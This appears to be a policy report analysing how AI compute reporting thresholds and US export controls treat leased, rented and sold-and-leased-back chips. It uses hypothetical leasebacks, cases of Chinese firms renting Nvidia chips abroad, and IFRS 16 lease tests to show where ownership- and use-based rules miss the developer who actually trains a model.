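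The revenue condition can also leave out a well-funded newcomer. A start-up could raise $3 billion, rent a cluster and train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations before it has any sales. If no larger company controlled it, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so California would not require it to publish a risk framework.

### Renting everything

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little computing capacity, but this does not exempt them from any of these laws. Each falls under the EU presumption once it places a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP on the European market, and under the state laws once it starts training one above 10²⁶. Both have revenues well over $500 million. Replacing a cloud contract with a lease, or transferring the hardware to a new legal entity, does not change the count, because the training run takes the same number of operations.

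Chip owners, by contrast, have no duties under these laws unless they also develop models. CoreWeave, with its 850,000 H100e, does not become a frontier developer when a customer trains a frontier model in its data centres. This is reasonable if the aim is to make developers manage the risks of their own models, but it also means that nobody else reports the training. A developer works out for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and these laws do not require the cloud company that billed it for the chips to confirm or dispute the result.

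The state laws do not require developers to publish how much computation went into a model. California's transparency report covers a model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, among other things, and New York's list is the same. The EU goes further by requiring providers to record the computing resources used in training and show that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request.

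Computation thresholds also leave out capacity that no one has used for training yet. A company could install a million H100e and have no duty under the state laws until it began a large training run. Those laws apply from the start of training, not only at release, and the EU's notification can come before training ends. But the BIS proposal would have given officials up to six months' notice of a new cluster, even if its user had no model planned.

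The rules also leave out most of the computation used to run models. Answering users' queries adds nothing to a model's training total, however many chips it occupies. At 40% of their rated speed, the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to reach a reporting threshold, in about 20 hours. Only the part that goes into training a particular model would count towards that model's total. The EU's treatment of synthetic data is a partial exception, because developers generate such data by running a model.

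The revoked duty to report clusters would have filled some of these gaps. It would have shown officials where very large training runs were possible, and when the chips were rented, the reports would have come from someone other than the developer. But it would have recorded the company holding the machines rather than the one using them. The computation laws apply to the user directly, but rely on the user's own reports.

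| Rule | What it counts | Who must report | Effect of a lease on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster duty (2023; revoked January 2025) | Capacity of each cluster: 10²⁰ FLOP/s in one data centre | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Lease of whole machines: lessor and lessee may both report. Cloud rental: provider reports, customer probably does not |
| BIS proposal, cluster duty (2024; still a proposal in February 2026) | Capacity of each cluster: over 10²⁰ FLOP/s | American companies acquiring, developing or coming into possession of the cluster | As above for new machines; unclear for a seller that leases its own cluster back |
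| Executive Order 14110 and BIS proposal, model duty (same status) | Computation: over 10²⁶ operations of training | Developer | None |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Computation: over 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training | Provider that places the model on the EU market | None |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Computation: over 10²⁶ operations of training; heavier duties if revenue with affiliates exceeds $500 million | Frontier developer | None |
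| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Frontier developer | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026; risk framework due from January 2028) | Same as California | Frontier developer | None |

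## Can a lease take a company below an ownership threshold?

A sale-and-leaseback can take a company below a threshold that counts only the chips it owns, even though the company keeps using all of them. The computation laws now in force avoid this problem because they count a model's training operations. A threshold on computing capacity, like the one in Executive Order 14110, has to define which machines count as a company's, and whether a lease matters depends largely on the verb in that definition, such as "own" or "use".

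### A hypothetical leaseback

Suppose that a rule requires a report from any company with more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total, and that a developer owns 120,000 H100s. Both the developer and the rule are hypothetical. An H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so the developer has:

120,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.19 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

The developer must therefore report. To raise money, it then sells 60,000 of the chips to a financing vehicle and immediately leases them back. Independent investors own the vehicle, which has no other chips. The developer and the vehicle now each own 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chips stay in the developer's data centre, its staff still run them, and it trains the same models as before.

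If the rule applies to a company that "owns" the capacity, neither company has to report. The developer sold only half of its 120,000 chips, but the half it kept is also below the threshold, so all 120,000 drop out of the reports.

If the rule applies to a company that "owns or possesses" the capacity, the developer adds the 60,000 leased chips in its building to the 60,000 it owns. Its total is again 1.19 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so it must report.

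The result is less certain if the rule applies to a company that "owns or controls" the capacity, counted together with its affiliates. A developer that decides what its leased machines do could be said to control them, in which case all 120,000 chips would count toward its total. But in company law "control" usually means power over another company, and the mention of affiliates supports that reading. The developer would then add only the chips of companies it controls. It does not control the vehicle, so its total would stay at 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

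If the rule applies to a company that "uses" the capacity, the developer counts every chip, and the sale makes no difference.

These results also depend on the number format. At 8-bit speed, the 60,000 chips the developer kept would come to 1.19 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s by themselves. The developer would have to report under all four wordings, and under "owns" the vehicle would have to report too. For a developer of this size, not specifying the format, as in the executive order, could matter as much as the choice of verb.

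If a threshold applies to each cluster rather than to a company's total, the sale may not take the chips below it. If fast links connect all 120,000 chips in one data centre, the cluster still has 1.19 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s after the sale. A rule could require anyone who owns part of such a cluster to report, and the sale would then add a second reporter. The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, did not mention companies that hold only part of a cluster.

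### Renting from several providers

Now suppose the developer owns no chips and rents 40,000 H100s from each of three unrelated cloud companies. It uses the same 1.19 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s as before, but each provider supplies only about 4.0 × 10¹⁹.

If the rule counts only chips a company "owns", the developer has none to count, and whether any provider reports depends on how many chips each one owns. If the providers own no chips beyond those they lease to the developer, none of them reports. If each owns 400,000 H100s, each has about 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and reports its whole fleet, but doesn't necessarily name the developer.

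Adding "possesses" solved the leaseback problem but probably doesn't help here, because the cloud companies both own and house the machines. Who "controls" the machines is again arguable. The customer chooses the jobs, but the provider can repair the machines, cut off access or move the customer to other chips.

Under "uses", all 120,000 chips count toward the developer's total, provided the rule adds up capacity from different providers. But none of the three providers could check that total from its own records, because each knows only about its own 40,000 chips. A threshold applied to each cluster separately would miss the developer even under "uses", because none of the three clusters reaches 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

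The table gives the results for a threshold on a company's total capacity.

| Wording | Half sold and leased back | Rented from three small providers | Rented from three large providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Owns" | No report | No report | Providers report their fleets |
| "Owns or possesses" | Developer reports all 120,000 | Probably no report | Providers report; developer probably does not |
| "Owns or controls", with affiliates | Developer reports only if "controls" refers to chips | Developer reports only if choosing the jobs counts as control | Providers report; developer does so only if choosing the jobs counts as control |
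| "Uses" | Developer reports all 120,000 | Developer reports all 120,000 | Developer reports all 120,000 |

### When a landlord runs the machines

The wording "owns or possesses" covered the leaseback because the developer ran the leased machines in its own building. Companies also put machines in other companies' data centres. If the landlord supplies only space, power and cooling, and the developer's staff have the keys to the locked area where the machines are kept, the developer probably still possesses them.

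Possession is much less clear if the landlord's technicians install, repair and restart the machines while the developer connects only over a network. The landlord has physical control, but the developer has the exclusive right to use the machines. A lawyer could argue that either company possesses them, or that both do.

Suppose a landlord runs the 60,000 leased chips in this way and has no others. If possession means physical control, the developer counts the 60,000 chips it still owns, the landlord counts the 60,000 it possesses, and the vehicle counts the same 60,000 because it owns them. Each has 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and none reports, so the wording fails just as "owns" did. If an exclusive right to use the chips is enough for possession, the developer counts all 120,000 and reports.

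The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have settled this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined twelve terms in it, including "company" and "United States", but not "possession". Two more law firms' summaries departed from its wording. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* describes it as applying to "developers and owners", which would leave out a company that leases a cluster someone else built. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* refers to "AI developers and hardware providers", which might include the lessor.

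A drafter could remove most of the doubt by stating that a lessee with exclusive use possesses the machines, even if someone else runs them, and that two companies can possess the same chips. Some chips would then appear in two reports.

### Unreported chips and misattributed chips

The examples fail in two different ways. In the leaseback under "owns", the chips go unreported because each holder is below the threshold. When the developer rents from large cloud companies, the chips are reported, but under those companies' names.

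Unreported chips are probably a worse problem than misattributed ones, because the regulator's total is too low and it may not know whom to ask about the missing chips. If chips are only misattributed, the total can still be right, and the regulator can ask the owner who its customers are. But officials may question the wrong company about model safety, while the developer has no duty.

Misattribution is more likely when owners are large, because their other chips already put them over the threshold. CoreWeave owns several times the capacity needed to reach the example's threshold, and the American hyperscalers own far more. If a rule counts each company's whole fleet, any chip these companies rent out will appear in some company's report.

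A financing vehicle may hold only the chips from a single deal, so it can be a small owner even if its investors are very rich. Unreported chips could therefore become more common as more capacity moves into such vehicles. This depends on deal size, because a vehicle with 200,000 H100s would exceed the threshold by itself.

Both failures can happen at once. If the vehicle in the leaseback owned another 100,000 H100s and leased them to other companies, it would report all 160,000 of its chips under its own name, including the 60,000 that the developer leases. The 60,000 that the developer kept would still go unreported.

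Requiring companies to follow up after they report could help officials notice when one drops below the threshold. Under the 2024 proposal, after a company reported, it would have had seven quarters in which it had to either report new activity or confirm that it had none. BIS did not propose asking in these follow-ups whether the company had sold chips that it still used. A rule could add that question, but only companies that had already crossed the threshold would have to answer it.

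### Adding up holdings under common ownership

The usual fix for an ownership test is to add up the chips that related companies own. This works well when the chips belong to a company's subsidiaries. If four subsidiaries own 30,000 H100s each, each has only about 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the parent's total is 1.19 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the parent would have to report.

American export controls provide a detailed model for this. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. The restrictions used to cover a listed company's branches, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. BIS worried that listed companies could avoid the restrictions by creating new subsidiaries, and it kept having to add names to the list. Its Affiliates Rule, in the Federal Register (2025),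 extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities together hold at least 50%, directly or through other companies.

In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so C is subject to the stricter of the two owners' restrictions. The same restrictions apply to Company D, because C owns half of it. This rule is stricter than multiplying the stakes, which would give A and B only 25% of D between them.

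Exporters have to find out who owns their customers and can be liable even for an honest mistake. An exporter that knows a listed entity owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the size of the stake, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. BIS acknowledges that ownership records can be opaque in some countries.

In the hypothetical leaseback, the same test would count the financing vehicle's 60,000 chips as the developer's if the developer owned half of the vehicle. The developer's total would then return to 1.19 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But independent investors own the vehicle, and a lease does not give the developer a stake in it. The Affiliates Rule is about exports and does not mention chip lessors, but its ownership test does not appear to connect a company with an unrelated lessor.

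Lowering the percentage would not help either, because the developer has no stake in an unrelated lessor. BIS invited comments on a threshold below 50%, which would bring in more joint ventures. BIS also treats significant minority stakes and shared board members as a "red flag" that calls for further checks. A similar provision in a chip rule might draw attention to a lessor like Valor, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, but it would not by itself add Valor's chips to SpaceX's total.

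Adding up holdings on the lessor's side can attribute chips to the wrong company. If one investment firm owned several small investment vehicles, their combined chips might cross the threshold, but the report would name the investment firm instead of the developer using the chips. This method also wouldn't work for the developer that rents from three unrelated cloud companies, because those companies have no common owner.

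A 50% test can also count chips twice. If two developers each own half of a joint venture with 60,000 H100s, all 60,000 count towards both developers' totals. This does little harm in export controls, where the question is whether a company needs a licence, but a regulator measuring national capacity would have to remove the duplicates.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November and scheduled its automatic return a year later. The law firm Dechert's analysis, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), notes that the suspension followed a trade agreement between the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)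 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. BIS has not repealed or revised the rule, and did not consider the public comments when deciding on the suspension or its extension.

### Looking past the legal owner

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has applied a 50% ownership test for much longer and has had to consider more than ownership percentages. *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes guidance OFAC issued in March 2026 on sham transactions. Warning signs in the guidance include a sale on commercially unreasonable terms, a transfer with no clear business purpose, and a sanctioned person's continued involvement in using the property.

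OFAC had already acted on this approach in June 2025, when it announced a penalty of about $216 million against GVA Capital, a venture capital firm that had managed investments for the sanctioned Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. The firm had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not subject to sanctions because no sanctioned person owned half of it. OFAC rejected that opinion, partly because the firm's senior managers had dealt with Kerimov personally and knew he still had an interest in the investment.

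A chip rule could include a similar clause, but it probably would not change the result of the hypothetical leaseback. One warning sign, the seller's continued use of the property, is present in every leaseback. If the price is fair and the developer needed the money, the other warning signs are absent and the vehicle really does own the chips. A rule has to count something besides ownership to cover genuine leases. For instance, the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that provide significant computing capacity "to or for" certain companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

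### The case for ownership tests

Ownership still appeals to regulators because it is easier to establish who owns a chip than who uses it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Use is closer to what deserves scrutiny, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies' potential role in AI regulation, also identifies the companies that warrant attention by their compute usage. But ownership is better documented, because a sale leaves a contract and an invoice, and a lender that accepts chips as collateral has its own reasons to check who owns them.

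Title also changes less often than use. In a five-year lease, title may change hands at the start and perhaps again at the end, whereas either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their cloud contract on 90 days' notice. A shared cluster can switch between customers' jobs within a day. An annual list could therefore stay fairly accurate for owners but might be out of date for users by the time officials read it.

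Counting each chip under a single owner also makes totals easier to add up. Joint ventures and other arrangements can complicate ownership, but a chip usually has fewer owners than users. Companies can also predict their duties more easily under an ownership rule. Jenner & Block call OFAC's 50% test a bright line that businesses can rely on, but warn that meeting it is no longer enough.

Finally, an owner of AI chips has something valuable to lose if it ignores the rule. This is a strong reason to make large cloud companies report, since they have other assets and continuing businesses, but a weaker reason to make a financing vehicle report. The vehicle may own billions of dollars' worth of chips, but its lenders often have first claim on them, so a regulator might collect little of a fine. The vehicle may also have no staff who could answer questions about the chips.

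An ownership test therefore works better for counting chips than for deciding which developers have safety duties. A list of owners can give officials a reasonable total and a company to contact about each group of chips. Whether officials can then identify the developer depends on what the owner knows about its lessees or customers and whether the rule requires the owner to disclose it.

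## What happened when export controls followed the buyer of a chip?

American export controls are the best real-world test so far of a rule that depends on who buys a chip, although they restrict who may receive advanced chips rather than set reporting requirements. Since November 2023, they have covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are delivered. Some Chinese companies now rent chips that other companies have bought.

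### From the destination to the company

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on where a chip was going. An exporter needed a licence to send these chips to China, but a Chinese company could still buy them through a subsidiary in a country the controls didn't cover.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control that followed the company. From 17 November 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so an exporter should expect a refusal.

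Suppose a company ordered H100s for a data centre in Malaysia. The exporter needed a licence if the buyer was a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but not if it was an unrelated Malaysian company buying them for its own work. If the unrelated company rented the chips to the Chinese one, the need for a licence depended on whether the chips counted as being for the Malaysian company or for the Chinese one.

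The control reached beyond the holder of legal title. BIS cited a Chinese cloud provider operating in a third country as an example of a covered company. It also had a parallel rule for foreign-made chips, which matters because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Under that rule, the purchaser, the consignee or the end user could trigger the requirement. A Chinese company that leased whole machines and took delivery of them abroad would probably have been a consignee, even if the lessor kept title. Cloud rental was harder to fit under the rule because the customer uses the chips but never receives them.

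An exporter also had to find out where its customer's ultimate parent was headquartered. BIS asked for comments on how to define a headquarters and whether exporters could get the information they needed. In January 2025 it wrote that, according to credible public reporting, Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The rule's wording had covered such purchases since November 2023, so any made after that would be a failure of enforcement.

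### Is renting out a chip an export?

Long before companies rented AI chips in large numbers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company in an advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It would still need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

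In the same opinion, BIS considered an older condition that did depend on use. Some computers could leave the United States without a licence only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to cloud systems when no one could tell which machine a customer was using. That reasoning fits poorly with today's large AI contracts, in which a customer may rent an identifiable set of racks for years. The opinion's main argument, that the provider sends nothing to the customer, still applies to these contracts.

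However, shipping the chips to Malaysia is itself an export. If the seller knows that they will mainly serve a Chinese company, it is arguably exporting them "for" that company. BIS did not say so in 2023, but it asked for comments on whether cloud providers needed further rules. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and* (2023), the new controls did not restrict those providers.

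BIS adopted that argument in November 2026, when it issued its remote-access rule and said that the 2023 control already applied if a covered company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. The National Law Review (2026) treats this as a retroactive prohibition that will surprise many companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026), another law firm's analysis, more cautiously calls the earlier position on remote access "less settled".

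WilmerHale also points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. That support makes it harder to blame companies for thinking that rental was lawful. It does not prove that BIS thought it lacked the power, because an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

### A broader rule that BIS never enforced

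The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. BIS would have considered the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted. The rule set quotas for countries and treated companies differently depending on where they were headquartered.

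Smaller orders would have needed no licence, up to a yearly limit for each customer of 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP), the American export-control measure of a chip's power. A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the limit came to about 1,700 H100s.

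Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule therefore provides no evidence about how well quotas by country or headquarters work.

The new rule moved the part of the 2023 control covering the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that it did, including for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

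By then the United States had also begun to consider some sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition was that the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The 2023 control did not explicitly require this of a data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese company that bought chips under one of these licences could therefore have clearer duties about remote users than a Malaysian company that rented similar chips to Chinese customers.

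### Chips in Jakarta, a user in Shanghai

The rental with the most precise public figures involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. It gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs by exploiting*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation from November 2025. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres then sold Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, 32 server racks with 72 chips each (2,304 in total) for about $100 million, and Indosat provided the computing capacity to INF Tech.

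Tom's Hardware places the chips in Indonesia, and the deal only makes sense as a rental if they stayed there. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* instead describes them as going "to China". Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time because the buyer wasn't Chinese and the chips weren't delivered to China.

The case looks less certain under the reading BIS announced in November 2026. If INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's capacity, and the exporter knew it would, the 2023 control might have required a licence. PC Gamer reports that Indosat bought the servers after securing its Chinese customer, which could be evidence of what the companies knew. None of this shows that any of the companies broke the law.

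On the seller's side, Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owned a third of Aivres's parent. That stake was below the Affiliates Rule's 50% threshold, and Aivres was selling the servers rather than receiving them abroad. An ownership check would have found this Chinese connection to the seller but missed INF Tech, which was not among the owners.

Measured by TPP, the 32 racks supply about 5,200 H100e, roughly 0.3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is small for a leading developer, but it is three times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. Running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, the racks could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about four weeks.

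### Training by the largest Chinese companies

The evidence about Alibaba and ByteDance is less detailed, although both are far larger than INF Tech. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, reported in November that both companies were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter. Reuters said in *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) that it could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia declined to comment.

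The sources said training abroad had increased steadily after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The timing suggests the controls were one reason for the move. Foreign companies in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia owned the data centres, according to TechSpot. One data-centre operator in Singapore, quoted in OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, called the practice "all legally compliant". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim matches what lawyers concluded about INF Tech.

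Smaller developers were doing something similar. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with data in March 2025 to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. Malaysia's government began checking that report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025).

### A fund that bought servers to lease

The closest parallel to an American financing vehicle appears in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases of Hard* (Huang and Lin, 2025), the report that Malaysia was checking. In January 2025 a director of a Malaysian family office put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The director recalled being told to "move fast before the rules tighten up". The fund's manager first found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers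 for a data centre in Malaysia.

An exporter who checked only this buyer's owners might have found a fund with Malaysian money and no Chinese parent. The relevant information was in the fund's customer contracts. Unlike in Valor's leases to xAI, some customers were in China while the servers were in Malaysia. Those customers may well have bought a remote service without taking possession of a machine, which would make the "leasing" closer to cloud rental.

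The headquarters control made chips outside China more valuable to Chinese customers, which gave investors a reason to buy them. The fund was not necessarily set up to defeat the control, since its investor expected profits and its manager had customers in three countries.

### Alleged smuggling

Rental leaves the chips in the country the exporter sent them to, while smuggling takes them to a restricted place or recipient without the required licence. Journalists and officials sometimes call both "evasion", but for most of this period only smuggling was clearly illegal.

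Outsiders can find it difficult to tell remote use of chips from illegal export to China, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company with close ties to Chinese technology companies, shows. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that in mid-2024 Megaspeed was about to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year, and that Commerce Department officials were investigating whether it was helping Chinese companies get around the controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If its chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them remotely, it was doing roughly what Indosat did, on a larger scale. Sending the chips on to China without a licence would have violated the rules under any reading, but outsiders can't tell from Megaspeed's purchases alone which happened.

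By contrast, The Wire China describes an American prosecution over the physical movement of chips. Federal investigators allege that a Texas businessman bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo for a smuggling scheme that began in October 2024 and lasted eight months. A use-based test would add little in such a case, because existing controls already prohibit the shipment. Officials instead need better evidence of where chips are.

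### How much do Chinese companies rent abroad?

No reliable public estimate of the total seems to exist. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for Chinese ownership excludes rented chips. Import statistics do not help much either. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have often ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review, but their data centres also serve customers from elsewhere.

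Forecasts of data-centre construction have the same problem, because they estimate what operators will build but not who will use it. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports that the consultancy SemiAnalysis expects nearly half of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, to include AI processors.

A rough calculation from Megaspeed's planned spending suggests that chip rental could be large enough to matter. At the price Indosat paid, $2 billion would buy about 46,000 Blackwell chips, or some 105,000 H100e. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. If Megaspeed completed the purchases and rented everything to Chinese customers, it alone would have added about a tenth to that total. It is uncertain whether Megaspeed did either, and it may have bought older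 chips at different prices.

### The review of August 2026

In the summer of 2026 American officials began to collect this information themselves. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips it cannot* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that BIS's enforcement staff were reviewing how Chinese AI companies gained access to Nvidia chips overseas. They were making one list of countries where black markets supplied restricted chips to China, and another of countries with chips that Chinese companies used remotely. Stanciuc calls the second list unusual for an enforcement office, because remote access was not then illegal.

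In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, and BIS began its review a few days later.

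Commerce had earlier shelved several draft rules, including one that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand to prevent smuggling. It was also unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts, since its powers developed around the movement of physical goods. The House had passed a bill to settle that question, but the Senate had not. Nearly three years after the headquarters control took effect, the government was still working out where Chinese companies rented chips and whether it could stop them.

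### From a ban to a duty to report

The headquarters control could link a Chinese company to its own subsidiaries, but not clearly to an unrelated chip owner such as Indosat. The ownership tests in the hypothetical leaseback have the same limit.

Companies would probably do less to avoid a reporting rule than they have done to get around export controls. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has a strong reason to rent them abroad, even if this is slower or more expensive. Having to file a quarterly form would give an American developer a much weaker reason to restructure its contracts. But a reporting rule based on ownership could miss OpenAI and Anthropic anyway, because they already rent their chips for other reasons.

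These rentals are also not evidence about sale-and-leaseback, because INF Tech never owned the chips it used, and the reports on Alibaba and ByteDance describe foreign-owned data centres.

### Can someone cut off the user?

Rental may still be safer for the United States than a sale. Indosat keeps possession of a chip in Jakarta and can end INF Tech's access without recovering any equipment. American officials can put pressure on Indosat, which presumably wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips. They have much less influence over a chip that has reached a data centre in China. A government that drove Chinese customers out of foreign data centres might also lose information that the operators could provide about those customers.

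This is a good reason to prefer supervised rental to unsupervised sales, but the controls provided little supervision. Under the 2009 opinion, a cloud provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. A government cannot order a provider to cut off a developer it does not know is there. Before November 2026, it was also doubtful whether BIS had the authority to give such an order.

An annual report on who rents which chips would also usually arrive too late to stop a large training run, which could finish within weeks on INF Tech's racks. Once training ends, the customer can copy the model's weights to its own machines and keep using the model even after losing access to the chips.

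## How could a rule define the user of a chip?

A company could count as a chip's user because it houses the chip, operates it, decides what work it does or receives the results. In large AI projects, these are often different companies. Other fields have long had to make a similar choice for leased ships, power plants and railway cars, and their definitions differ because their rules have different purposes.

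To compare their tests, suppose that a financing vehicle owns 200,000 H100s. A data-centre company leases all of them for five years, installs them in its building and runs them. A developer then rents 70% of the capacity for three years and sends its jobs over a network, while several small customers rent the rest. The companies are hypothetical and unrelated. The developer's share is:

140,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.39 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

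This exceeds the 10²⁰ FLOP/s threshold in Executive Order 14110, so a rule with that threshold would cover the developer only if the developer counted as the user.

### Accounting: who directs the machine

Accountants need to distinguish a company that leases a machine from one that buys a service, because most leases go on the customer's balance sheet and services do not. IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* (IFRS 16), which companies in most large economies outside the United States follow, treats a contract as a lease if it meets three conditions:

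- the contract concerns an identified asset;
- the customer has the right to obtain substantially all of the economic benefits from using it; and
- the customer has the right to direct its use, which usually means deciding how and for what purpose it is used.

Running or maintaining an asset does not by itself count as directing its use. In one case in the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples*, a customer hires a particular ship for five years and decides where it sails and what it carries. The customer is the lessee even though the owner supplies the crew and the customer may not replace them.

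Receiving all of the output is not enough either. In two of the examples, a customer buys all the power a plant produces. The customer leases the plant if it can tell the supplier when to generate power and how much. If the contract fixed the amounts and times in advance, and the customer neither designed nor runs the plant, it has only bought electricity.

Possession also matters little in deciding who uses a chip. If a telecommunications company installs servers at a customer's premises to provide a network service and decides how the servers carry the data, the customer does not lease them. Someone who sends questions to a chatbot is in a similar position, because they supply data but have no say over what the servers are used for.

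In the hypothetical chain, the data-centre company leases all 200,000 chips from the vehicle. It rents them out instead of using them itself, but subleasing is one way to obtain an asset's benefits.

Whether the developer is also a lessee depends on its contract. Suppose the contract assigns it particular racks holding 140,000 chips. The developer is the lessee of those racks because they are physically distinct, nobody else can use them, and it decides what they run. It qualifies even though it has only 70% of the building's capacity, because it has all the capacity of those racks.

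### When the provider can swap the machines

Now suppose the contract promises 70% of a shared pool, and the data-centre company's software sends each job to whichever machines are free. The developer trains the same model with the same amount of computation, but it probably has no lease, because under IFRS 16 a share of capacity that is not physically distinct counts as an identified asset only if it is substantially all of the total capacity. The standard sets no percentage, but 70% would be hard to defend as "substantially all".

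A supplier's right to swap machines can have the same effect. In another illustrative example, a customer books freight capacity equal to ten rail cars for five years, and the supplier fills the orders from a large pool of similar cars. The customer leases no cars because the supplier can swap them freely and benefits from doing so.

In the pooled version of the chain, IFRS 16 therefore identifies only the data-centre company as a lessee, because it leases the chips from the vehicle. If the data-centre company owned the chips, there would be no lessee. This is a serious weakness in a test for cloud rental, where the service often lets the provider move customers between machines.

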